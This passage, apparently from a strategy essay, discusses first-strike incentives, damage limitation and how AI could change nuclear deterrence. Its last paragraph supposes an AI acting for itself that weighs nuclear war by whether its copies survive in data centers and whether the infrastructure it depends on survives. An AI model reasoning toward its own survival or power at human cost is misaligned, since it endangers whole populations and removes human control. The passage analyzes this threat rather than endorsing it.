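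Accepting some retaliation would make the attack much easier. In the formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the prize needed to justify a first strike rises in proportion to the damage from retaliation, if the cost of the attempt is small. A ruler who gave that damage a tenth as much weight would therefore strike for a prize a tenth as large.

Strategists have long disagreed about the value of a strike that destroys only part of an enemy's arsenal. Many academics think that even 10% of Russia's or China's arsenal would do so much damage that destroying the other 90% would matter little. American policy has long favored damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, AI could matter a great deal even if it never made a perfect strike possible. But a leader who planned on losing two cities could not know that the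 losses would stop there, and few governments have ever had a reason to accept even that many.

An AI acting for itself might have fewer reasons to hold back, because it would have no citizens to protect and copies of it could keep running in surviving data centers. But it would still depend on power stations, chip factories and the people or robots that ran them. Unless these were also numerous and widely spread, a few dozen surviving warheads could do it great harm.
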